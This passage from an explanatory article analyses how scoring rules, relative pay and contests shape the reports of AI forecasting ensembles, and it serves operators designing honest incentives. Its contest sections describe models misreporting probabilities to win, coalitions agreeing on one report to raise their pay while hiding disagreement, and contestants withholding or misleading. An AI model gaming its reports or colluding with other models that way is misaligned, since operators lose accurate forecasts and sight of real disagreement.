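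The researchers then let the agents question each other before voting. Unanimity fell again in eight of the nine cases, but accuracy did not recover. On the trading failures, the groups stayed 17 to 35 points below those that had never read each other's reviews. On the clinic failures, questioning lowered accuracy by another 13 to 16 points. The agents had picked up suspicions from their peers that they would not have had alone.

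### Forecasters who compare notes

Individual forecasts can also improve without improving the ensemble's forecast. If the two members from the earlier example, at 0.5 and 0.9, confer and both move to 0.7, their average error falls, but the ensemble's forecast is still 0.7. Contact between members helps the operator only if it produces a better ensemble forecast than combining forecasts made alone.

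Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, made that comparison on real forecasts. They had groups of three models forecast 202 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Each model forecast alone, read the whole group's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median. Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other groups had three copies of one of these models. The models in a group received either the same background information or different pieces of it. The researchers scored forecasts by log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

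| Group | Background information | Log loss, alone → after reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Same for all | 0.501 → 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Different for each | 0.475 → 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 → 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 → 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, while groups of copies did not improve. The evidence is thin, because the one significant result would miss the 0.0125 threshold used in a standard correction for four tests. But the evidence for a difference between mixed groups and copies is a little stronger than in the separate tests. When all models had the same information, the changes in the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, or roughly 2.5 standard errors calculated from the paper's figures.

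Schneider and Schramm had expected the models to gain by pooling different information, but the background information did not measurably improve forecasts even when a model had all of it. The gain in mixed groups therefore more likely came from models that interpreted similar material differently and could spot each other's mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that debate between copies of the same model leaves their shared error in place.

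Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google talk in a chat room until they agreed. One of the four tasks was a real forecast of 44 events at the 2026 World Cup. For each event, they collected 12 forecasts from models working alone and four from separate groups of three. The average of the group forecasts was more accurate than the average of the individual ones on 31 of the 44 events. It was also statistically indistinguishable from prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, even though the models had no web search and their training data ended before the tournament draw.

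Favourites won 35 of the 44 events, so part of the gain could have come from discussion making the models more confident in favourites. The researchers also did not test groups of copies of one model on football. They did test them on counting plastic disks in photographs and judging conference papers, and in both, discussion helped mixed groups but not groups of copies. In the disk task, seeing each other's numbers helped the models a little, and discussion helped more.

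On football, the best single model, Google's, still beat the mixed groups. Anthropic's was the best single model on the conference papers, and an operator could not have known in advance which to choose. Discussion made the members of each group agree, but the design kept the four groups apart, so none could copy another and the average still combined four separate conversations.

### Copying a displayed price

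A forecaster can also copy a number that summarises many other people's forecasts. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives models the current market or community forecast with some of its questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models repeated it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

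Copying an accurate price is a reasonable way to be accurate, and many models would have done better if they had copied it more closely. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, converted from the benchmark's index, were about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so the models lost some of the gain from seeing the price by adjusting it.

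*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes the same pattern in a live forecasting test. Two models that relied heavily on the market price had Brier scores that were worse than the market's but within 5% of it. An ensemble of such models would look accurate but give its operator almost no information beyond the market price.

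Seeing a consensus can also make forecasts worse. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast companies' earnings per share with and without the consensus of professional analysts. When the models saw the consensus, the share of their forecasts inside the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%. But their forecasts were further from the reported earnings on average, and the share that beat the best analyst fell by 7 percentage points.

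A forecasting system that is given the market price can still improve on it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.075 on questions where the market price alone scored 0.096. An earlier leading system, given the same price, scored 0.109. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, wrote in its July 2026 post *Not So Fast* that whether today's top-ranked systems add any information beyond the price is "entirely unexplored". Dominus found that one highly ranked entry was within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions, but notes that a close match doesn't prove copying.

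### When contact helps and when it harms

The right response to another forecast depends on what is behind it. Suppose an event starts at even odds, a model's own evidence puts it at 0.6, and a peer reports 0.9:

| What is behind the peer's 0.9 | What the model should report |
|---|---|
| Separate, independent evidence | 0.93 |
| Everything the model has, and more | 0.9 |
| The same evidence, which both read with some random error | About 0.75 |
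| The same evidence, in a more confident tone | 0.6 |

Suppose a model forecasts 0.6 and its peer forecasts 0.9. If they have separate evidence, their odds multiply to 13.5 (1.5 × 9), a probability of 0.93, which is higher than the model would get by copying the peer or averaging the two forecasts. If the peer sounds confident but has no evidence, the model should keep its own forecast. A model that sees only the 0.9 cannot tell these cases apart, and one that always moves partway toward its peer's forecast will be wrong in most of them.

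Reasons can help a model tell whether a peer's answer rests on evidence. In the forecasting experiments in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026), groups that exchanged reasons had a better Brier score (0.178) than groups that exchanged only their forecasts (0.211). But reasons can also persuade a model when the peer has no evidence. In the exam experiment, the peers had none, yet models changed their answers most often when they saw reasons.

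## Paying each forecaster for its own accuracy

The simplest scheme rewards each model based only on its own forecast and the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the probability it believes. But reading the other models' forecasts will usually change that probability, and the model then does best by reporting the new one.

### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

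Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. A scoring rule is proper if no report gives a better expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

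For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so the forecaster expects

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probability. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

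Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it should claim to be certain. The log score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it punishes confident mistakes much more heavily, which matters when the score is used as a training reward.

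The proof also assumes that the forecaster maximizes its average payment. A forecaster that dislikes risk might instead value a payment s at −e^(−s), a standard form of risk aversion. If it gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its payment is minus the Brier score, its best report is about 0.64, because moving towards 0.5 narrows the gap between its possible payments. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows how to restore honest reporting by choosing payments whose value to the forecaster is itself a proper score, but the operator then has to know how risk-averse the forecaster is.

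### Honest forecasters move towards each other

The formula for the expected penalty also shows how much a model loses by ignoring other forecasts. In the earlier example, a model's own evidence puts an event at 0.6 and a peer with separate evidence reports 0.9, so the model's belief should become 0.93. If it still reports 0.6, it raises its expected penalty by (0.93 − 0.6)², or about 0.11. That is a large increase, given that always answering 0.5 earns a penalty of 0.25. Paying for individual accuracy therefore rewards the model for changing its forecast in response to its peer's.

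Whether the movement hurts the ensemble depends on how the operator combines the reports. Suppose three forecasters take turns estimating a company's earnings next quarter. Each has a private signal equal to the truth plus independent noise of variance σ², and no other reason to favour one value over another. Each sees the earlier reports and honestly reports the mean of its own signal and any signals it can infer from them. The second reports the mean of two signals. The third can work out the second signal by doubling the second report and subtracting the first, so it reports the mean of all three.

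| | Weight on signal 1 | Weight on signal 2 | Weight on signal 3 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00σ² |
| Second report | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50σ² |
| Third report | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33σ² |
| Average of these reports | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.46σ² |
| Average if nobody saw the others | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33σ² |

The average counts the first signal three times, because it is in every report. Its variance of 0.46σ² matches that of about 2.2 independent forecasters, so the ensemble has lost the equivalent of most of one member. The members' average squared error is 39% lower than if they had worked alone, but the ensemble's is 39% higher. An operator who tracked only individual scores would conclude that letting the models read each other's reports had improved the forecasts.

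Longer sequences lose proportionally more. The errors of the jth and kth reports have covariance σ²/max(j, k), and adding these up over all pairs gives an effective number of

N² / (2N − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N))

For ten forecasters this is 5.9, and for large groups it approaches N/2. No evidence is lost, however, because the last report contains every signal, equally weighted. An operator who used only that report would get the full benefit of N forecasters. The operator would also get the full benefit if all the models forecast alone, read each other's forecasts and then revised at the same time. In this ideal case, they would all report the mean of all the signals, so the reports would have zero spread and their average would make full use of the evidence.

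This result requires each forecaster to infer the evidence behind the reports it reads. *Tell Me Why* (2025), a paper on paying forecasters for their explanations, notes that exchanging probabilities reveals private information in finer detail than exchanging decisions. It cites a proof by Kong and Schoenebeck that exchanging probabilities can reveal all the evidence when signals are independent given the outcome. Language models that learned from much of the same text and read the same articles do not meet that condition. If an early forecaster relies too heavily on another's number, the error carries through to the last report.

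People who forecast company earnings show the same split between individual and group accuracy. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran an experiment on Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts and showed each new user the earlier ones. They hid the earlier forecasts from randomly chosen users and matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see them. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate than that of the matched forecasts for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. A simple sign test on that count gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.02, which is decent evidence but much weaker than the paper's reported p-value of below 0.0001.

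In a pilot with 13 announcements, the blind users could revise their forecasts after seeing the others'. The revised forecasts were individually more accurate, on average, for ten announcements. But the average of the original blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten announcements, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

Estimize awarded points for beating the Wall Street consensus, with larger gains and losses for bolder forecasts. This was not a proper scoring rule, and it gave users more reason to depart from the crowd than a Brier score would have. Users still put less weight on their own information when they could see other users' forecasts.

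Some evidence suggests that relying on others' predictions can have benefits. In *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2020) had 2,037 people, mostly financial professionals, predict asset prices before and after seeing a histogram of others' predictions. Sets of predictions that were more influenced by the histogram were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less from round to round, and they were more accurate in the round that ended with the Brexit vote. Both the lower variation and the Brexit result are weak evidence, because the study's seven rounds produced only seven outcomes.

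### Coarse answers lose evidence for good

In the three-forecaster sequence, the operator can recover every signal from the reports, but yes/no answers don't allow this. In the informational cascade described earlier, every forecaster after the first two gives the same answer whatever its own signal, so the last answer contains no more evidence than the third.

The damage also depends on what a forecaster does when its evidence is balanced. In the earlier example, such a forecaster follows its own signal, and the sequence settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If it tosses a coin instead, its answer reveals less about its signal, and the error rate rises to about 25%, according to a formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). A forecaster working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so even an endless sequence of them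 adds very little accuracy.

Yes/no answers can also hurt a group without a true cascade. Mann (2022), in *Optimising Collective Accuracy Among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition*, modelled 25 agents that choose between two options in turn and earn a reward only for being right. Each would be right two times in three on its own. An agent in this model can occasionally receive a signal strong enough to overturn any run of earlier choices, so its choice always depends at least a little on its own evidence. Even so, the results bunched at the extremes, with nearly everyone right or nearly everyone wrong. The average agent was right more often than it would have been alone, and the majority was right less often. (Mann also derives a reward that restores independence, by paying less for options that many have already chosen.)

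The Brier score doesn't prevent this if the forecasters have to round. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider forecasters whose signals are right 70% of the time, who face a squared-error penalty and may answer only 0, 0.5 or 1. The first expects a penalty of 0.30 if it follows its signal to 0 or 1, and 0.25 if it answers 0.5. It therefore answers 0.5 whatever its signal is, so later forecasters learn nothing from it and do the same. Removing the 0.5 option would help, because the first forecaster would then have to reveal its signal. Offering five evenly spaced answers reduces the typical long-run error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three.

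Even on a continuous scale, the wrong reward can lead forecasters to copy earlier answers. In Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model of herding, forecasters can name any number between 0 and 1 but are rewarded only if they hit the target exactly. A forecaster that thinks an earlier answer might be exactly right gains nothing by adjusting it slightly towards its own evidence, so it either copies the answer or abandons it. A strictly proper score with unrounded probabilities avoids this, because any change in belief, however small, changes the best report. An operator who wants forecasts made in sequence to reflect each forecaster's own evidence should therefore ask for probabilities to at least the nearest percentage point and avoid categories such as "likely".

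### Evidence that everyone already has

Honest reports can also overweight some of the evidence when the forecasters never see each other. Suppose every forecaster has the same common signal s, which summarises m observations, and forecaster i also has a private signal tᵢ that summarises l observations of its own. Its best estimate weights each signal by the number of observations behind it:

reportᵢ = (1 − w)s + wtᵢ, with w = l/(l + m)

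The average of the reports is (1 − w)s + wt̄, where t̄ is the mean of the private signals. The common signal s keeps its full weight of 1 − w however many forecasters there are, even though they all draw it from the same m observations. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) gives the estimate that someone with all the evidence would make: (ms + l × sum of the tᵢ)/(m + Nl).

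With ten forecasters and equally informative signals (m = l), the average puts a weight of 0.5 on the common signal instead of the ideal 1/11, and the variance of its error is about three times that of the ideal estimate. In this model the error correlation between any two forecasters is exactly 1 − w, here 0.5, even though no forecaster has copied another or misread anything. The average of the ten is therefore only as accurate as that of 1.8 independent forecasters, and adding more forecasters could never raise that number above two.

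A better way to score individual accuracy won't solve this. For the simple average to be ideal, each forecaster would have to put a weight of 10/11 on its private signal, which would raise its own expected squared error by 67%. A forecaster rewarded for its own accuracy has no reason to do this, although a contest that rewards exaggeration can push forecasters to put more weight on their private signals.

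Reweighting the forecasters doesn't solve it either, because any weight on a forecast applies to both its private and its shared information (*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, 2017). Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) found the same problem in a model of stock analysts in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast of Earnings*. Their correction moves the mean forecast further in the direction it has recently moved.

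Palley and Soll propose also asking each forecaster to predict the average of the others' reports. Suppose the common signal is 0.40, the private signals average 0.60, and forecasters weight the two equally. Their reports then average 0.50. Each forecaster expects the others to share the common signal but doesn't know their private signals, so the predictions of the others' average are lower, at 0.45. Adding a multiple of the 0.05 difference to the average report moves it away from the common signal and removes some of the excess weight on that signal.

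Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends adding twice the gap, which in this example gives 0.60, close to the ideal. In the model, for a large group, two is the largest multiple that never has a higher expected squared error than the simple average. The method beat the simple average on all twelve sets of human judgments, which covered subjects from calorie counts to basketball, and the improvement was statistically significant in ten. On one set of trivia questions, the typical error fell from 0.385 to 0.308. The tests did not include language models. The method also requires each model to forecast without seeing the others' forecasts, because a model that has seen them can compute their average, and the gap then carries no information.

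### Paying relative to the others

An operator might hope to create rivalry by paying each model for how much it beats the rest. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) describes a scheme that pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of all the others. With Brier penalties, the payment is the others' average penalty minus the forecaster's own. If three models report 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and the event happens, their penalties are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, and they receive −0.110, −0.005 and 0.115. The payments always add to zero, so the operator needs no budget.

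When the models submit at the same time, a model cannot change the amount subtracted from its payment, because that amount depends only on the outcome and the other models' reports. Its best report is therefore still the true probability, as under the plain Brier score, so relative pay adds no reason to differ from the others. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) use a baseline of this kind for language models and prove that honest prediction remains best whatever the others report, even for a model that has updated on their forecasts.

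A model whose forecast others will read can gain by lying, because its report affects the scores it is measured against. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that Kilgour and Gerchak's notion of honesty holds the other reports constant. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds with independent 70% signals, and the one that goes first has a "yes" signal. If it honestly reports 0.7, it expects a penalty of 0.21. The second adds its own signal and can expect a penalty of 0.18, so the first expects to be paid 0.18 − 0.21 = −0.03. If the first instead reports 1 and the second takes this at face value, no signal can change the second's forecast. Both then report 1 and receive the same penalty, so the first is paid 0. Under the plain Brier score, the same lie would have raised its expected penalty by 0.09.

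Forecasters that can coordinate have a further reason to report the same number. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, show that members of a coalition who disagree can always raise their total payment by agreeing on one report. Two models that believe 0.2 and 0.8 have Brier penalties totaling 0.68 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.5, the total is 0.50. The saving of 0.18 is twice the variance of their honest forecasts, and the models receive the gain from averaging that would otherwise have gone to the operator. The average forecast is 0.5 either way, but the operator pays more for it and no longer sees that the models disagreed. Relative pay has the same weakness when a coalition of two or more leaves someone out, and the coalition's gain then comes out of the outsiders' pay.

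### Which evidence to look for

A proper score rewards a model for reporting what it believes, but doesn't specify what it should read before forming a belief. Suppose two models can each consult one of two independent sources before forecasting an event with a prior probability of 50%. One source is right 70% of the time and the other 65%. Working separately, both models choose the better source because it gives an expected Brier score of 0.210 rather than 0.228 (lower is better). They then report the same number, so averaging their forecasts doesn't improve the score. If one model had used the weaker source instead, the average would have scored 0.205, and a full combination of the evidence 0.194, but that model's own expected reward would have been lower.

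Letting the models see each other's reports can help. Once one model has reported using the better source, the other gains nothing by consulting that source again. It scores best by reading the weaker source and combining the two, which lowers its expected penalty from 0.210 to 0.194. Rewarding each model for its own accuracy then encourages models to use different sources, provided they can see which sources the others have used.

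The incentive to gather a private signal weakens as reports accumulate, however. In the earnings sequence, a private signal reduces the second forecaster's expected squared error by σ²/2, but the tenth's by only σ²/90. If collecting a signal costs the equivalent of 0.02σ² in computing or search fees, the eighth forecaster does better to copy the seventh, and so does everyone after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that, in general, forecasters in a sequence eventually stop gathering private signals if the signals cost even a little. Each forecaster compares the cost with the improvement in its own score, and receives nothing for improving later forecasts.

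## Winner-take-all contests

In a winner-take-all contest, only the forecaster with the best score gets a reward. Galton's ox-guessers competed for prizes, and many rewards for forecasting still work this way. Witkowski and colleagues cite the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. An operator who keeps only the top-ranked model in an ensemble is also running such a contest, as is a developer who trains a model only on the best of several sampled answers.

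When only the best forecast wins a prize, a forecaster gains less from being close to the truth if many rivals are just as close. This gives forecasters a reason to differ from each other, which a proper scoring rule alone does not. These differences can make a large ensemble more accurate when it forecasts quantities, such as next quarter's sales, but the argument that they help with probabilities is much weaker.

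### Why one prize changes the best report

Suppose three forecasters know only that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest report wins. If all three report 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one moves to 0.49, it is closest whenever the outcome falls below 0.495, so it wins almost half the time. The move adds only 0.0001 to its expected squared error.

Witkowski and colleagues give a similar example for probabilities. One forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and another believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a 20% chance. If it reports 0.91 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance. This false report quadruples its expected chance of winning and raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.012.

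*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who each want a good score under a proper scoring rule but also want to beat the other. Such forecasters typically report probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which makes them look overconfident even when their beliefs are well calibrated. An operator who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

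Correction becomes impossible when forecasters go all the way to 0 or 1. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contest between two forecasters on one event, where only one of them has any evidence. If the informed forecaster knows that the probability is 0.3, it reports 0. The uninformed one believes 0.5 but picks 0 or 1 at random. Honest reports would have averaged 0.4, with an expected Brier score of 0.22. The contest raises the expected variance of the reports from 0.01 to 0.125, so it would look successful if judged by disagreement alone, but it worsens the expected score of the average to 0.275.

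If the models can see each other's answers, a model can instead report a probability just above or below everyone else's. Suppose nine models have put the chance of the Discord announcement at 0.30, and the tenth has evidence that makes it believe 0.40. Any report below 0.30 wins if there is no announcement, and any report above 0.30 wins if there is one. The tenth model thinks "no" is more likely, so it reports about 0.29, even though its evidence supports a probability higher than 0.30. It would report more than 0.30 only if it believed the probability was above 0.5. The operator therefore learns only which side of 0.5 the model's belief is on.

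People who win real contests do model their rivals. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning site, to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. Landgraf told Kaggle about combining a model of the games with a model of the other contestants' submissions, then searching for the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five, the places that earned a prize.

### When exaggeration helps the average

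When the members of an ensemble report honestly, the ensemble gives too much weight to evidence they all share, and a contest can counteract this. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2011; full paper published 2013) analyses a contest in which forecasters simultaneously report estimates of a quantity and the closest one wins.

Each forecaster sees a common signal and a private signal. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. The precision of everything the forecasters have in common, including what they believed beforehand, is m, and the precision of each private signal is n. The outcome also varies by chance around its expected value, in units that give this variation a precision of 1.

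An honest forecaster gives its private signal a weight of n/(m + n) and the common signal the rest. In a very large contest with n no greater than 1, the forecasters settle on a higher weight:

w = (√(n² + 4nm(m + 1)) − n) / (2m)

The formula comes from weighing accuracy against crowding. In a very large crowd, the expected prize for a report is proportional to the chance that the outcome lands beside it, divided by how densely rivals have packed that spot. Suppose all the rivals use the weight w. A forecaster then does best by using the same w only if

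mw² + nw = n(m + 1)

and the formula is the positive solution. Take a common precision of 1 and a private precision of 0.5. The equation becomes w² + 0.5w = 1, which gives w = 0.78, while the honest weight is 0.33.

The expected squared error of one forecaster is (1 − w)²/m + w²/n + 1. The three terms come from the common signal, the private signal and chance in the outcome. In the average of a very large crowd, the private errors cancel and (1 − w)²/m + 1 remains. The table applies these formulas with m = 1:

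| Private precision n | Weight on private signal, honest → contest | Error of one forecaster, honest → contest | Error of the large crowd's average, honest → contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 → 0.40 | 1.91 → 2.96 | 1.83 → 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.78 | 1.67 → 2.27 | 1.44 → 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 1.50 → 2.00 | 1.25 → 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 → 1.00, plus noise | 1.20 → 2.00 | 1.04 → 1.00 |

In the row for n = 0.5, every forecaster gets worse, but the crowd's error drops from 1.44 to 1.05, close to the minimum of 1. Exaggeration replaces an error that all the forecasters share with errors that differ from one forecaster to the next, and only errors that differ cancel in an average. Excluding error due to chance in the outcome, the correlation between two forecasters' errors falls from 0.67 to 0.04, which raises the ceiling on the effective number of forecasters from 1.5 to about 26.

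At n = 1 the weight on the private signal reaches 1, so the forecasters ignore the common signal. When n > 1, the private signals are so accurate, and therefore so highly correlated, that forecasters who reported them unchanged would cluster more tightly than the outcomes do. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that each forecaster instead adds random noise with variance (n − 1)/n to its private signal. This makes the reports exactly as scattered as the outcomes, so no position has a higher expected reward than any other.

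Lichtendahl and colleagues also point out a simple way to produce the same pattern. If a private signal is the average of four observations, the forecaster can report the last one and ignore the other three. The researchers take this as a sign that people's habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily may suit competitive forecasting. But the operator never receives three quarters of each forecaster's private evidence, and needs a large crowd to make up for the loss.

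### What breaks the result

The formula describes very large crowds, but AI ensembles usually have between three and fifteen members. If ten forecasters with a private precision of 4 followed the large-crowd strategy, the noise in their reports would not cancel completely, and their average would have an error of 1.10, compared with 1.056 if they reported honestly. At that precision, the contest would produce a smaller error than honest reporting only with more than 21 forecasters. With a private precision of 0.5, three would be enough.

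People in small groups also have less reason to exaggerate, because rivals are less likely to make the same prediction. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, tested this with contests of ten people. Each participant saw ten flips of a biased coin that were shown to everyone and ten shown only to them, then predicted the number of heads in 100 new flips. The closest prediction won £18. Since the two sets of flips were equally informative, the honest prediction was halfway between the estimates they implied.

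In a very large contest, the formula would give the private flips a weight of about 0.66, if one ignores what participants knew about the coins beforehand. When the two sets of flips suggest totals 20 points apart, this would shift a forecast about three points towards the private flips. Compared with people paid for their own accuracy, Peker's contestants shifted by −0.2 points on average, with a standard error of 0.7. They departed from the halfway point more often, but moved towards the shared flips almost as often as towards their own. Peker notes that small groups may have no stable pattern of exaggeration for contestants to settle on. The experiment did not test the prediction for large crowds, but it gives an operator with ten models little reason to expect the benefit.

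Private signals are also essential, because without them a contest can produce only noise. Suppose ten models all assign an event a probability of 0.8, for the same reasons, and models that tie for first place split the prize. If all ten reported 0.8, one could move to 0.81 and win 80% of the time. In one stable outcome, every model reports either 1 or 0 at random, choosing 1 about 83% of the time. The reports then differ widely even though the models have the same information. The expected Brier score of their average rises from 0.16 to 0.175, almost entirely because of the randomness.

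This example also shows why the result for quantities doesn't carry over to probabilities. A forecaster that exaggerates a sales estimate moves it in the direction of its private signal, so the average reflects more of that signal. A yes/no event resolves to 0 or 1, so the winning forecasts are at the ends of the scale. A forecaster whose private evidence raised its belief from 0.2 to 0.4 may still do best by reporting 0, which hides the evidence.

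The benefit also disappears if the operator already corrects for shared information. Suppose the common signal puts sales at 100 and the private signals average 130, with the same precisions as in the worked case. A large crowd's honest reports average 110 and its contest reports average 123, while the best estimate is 130. An operator who knows the common signal and the honest weight of one third can triple the gap between 100 and 110 and get 130 without a contest. Tripling the gap after a contest would overshoot to 170. The operator usually can't see the signals behind the forecasts, so *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* weights judges by their predictions of each other's answers.

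An operator who runs a contest must not penalise forecasters for poor individual scores. In the worked case, each forecaster's error is 36% higher than it would be with honest reporting, and Lichtendahl and colleagues warn against holding a contest and then penalising people for inaccuracy. An operator who regularly dropped the models with the worst Brier scores would remove those that had responded most strongly to the prize.

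### When a contest rewards imitation

A forecaster that is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Only an unusual run of surprises can make it lose, so it can protect its lead by moving its forecasts towards those of its rivals. Monroe and colleagues proved that honesty is not always the best strategy in a contest with many questions, although organisers often assume it is. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the rest know nothing. If the others answer close to 0.5, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by reporting halfway between 0.5 and the true probability than by reporting honestly, however many questions there are.

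A small calculation shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose a contest has 32 independent questions, and the forecaster with the lowest total Brier penalty wins. The leader knows that one answer to each question has a 70% chance of being correct, and every rival reports 0.5 on every question.

| Probability the leader gives the likelier answer | Most surprises it can survive | Chance of winning |
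|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 12 of 32 | 86.7% |
| 0.60 | 14 of 32 | 96.7% |
| 0.51 | 15 of 32 | 98.6% |

The leader does best by copying its rivals almost exactly and leaning very slightly towards the likelier answer. If it has nine rivals, this lowers the ensemble's average on each question from 0.52 to 0.501, which removes nearly all of the group's only useful evidence from the forecast. The incentive to copy is weaker when the lead is overwhelming. If the likelier answer to each question had a 90% chance of being right, a leader that knew this would win 99.9% of the time by being honest.

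The rivals would not stay at 0.5, since they can win only by taking risks. Monroe and colleagues show that under their conditions no equilibrium is close to honest, but nobody has worked out what the forecasters would do instead when there are more than two questions.

They also find that in the ordinary contest, two forecasters of similar skill, each unsure what the other will report, will both stay near their true beliefs. When the total scores are likely to be close, a slightly better score on any one question raises the chance of winning by a roughly proportional amount, so maximising the chance of winning is almost the same as maximising the score. The bound on how far the forecasters stray from their beliefs is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes 16 times as many questions. In this case the contest leaves the forecasts about as diverse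 as a Brier score would.

With several strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others and can expect to start behind. Monroe and colleagues therefore conjecture that strong forecasters will exaggerate too, which fits how Landgraf won. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, because forecasters have the most to gain from misreporting when they know they are far ahead or far behind. For an operator whose models compete over many questions, this means hiding the running scores as well as the forecasts.

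### What contestants look for and what they tell each other

A model paid for its own accuracy gains less from gathering evidence as more of the others report. Whether a prize gives it a stronger incentive seems to depend on what contestants can see. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people could gather evidence to make a task less risky. When participants knew nothing about their peers, competitive rewards could be associated with more evidence gathering than noncompetitive ones. When they knew what their peers were doing or how well they were doing it, competitive rewards were associated with less. The experiment tested people on a task other than forecasting, but the result suggests that an operator should not let models see each other's answers when they compete for a prize.

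A contest also discourages forecasters from sharing what they find, because a rival can use it to overtake them. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests this is one reason most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, have blank comments. It adds that contestants also have a reason to publish misleading information, though it describes this as not an urgent problem at the time. If a forecaster with a good record reports 100% without giving a reason, others can still guess that it knows something.

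For an ensemble, withholding reasons has mixed effects, because language models that see each other's reasons herd more but can also correct each other.

### Lotteries that make honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every lie. Suppose a forecaster is certain what its rivals will report. Each report it could make wins under some set of outcome combinations. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many such sets, so some different reports must win under the same combinations and therefore have the same chance of winning.

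Their solution is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. For one question and N forecasters, each forecaster wins with probability

1/N + (1/N) × (its own score − the average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The bracket is the relative payment from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Honesty maximises the expected payment when forecasters report simultaneously, so here it also maximises their chance of winning. A forecaster's attitude to risk no longer matters, because there is only one prize and a higher chance of it is always better.

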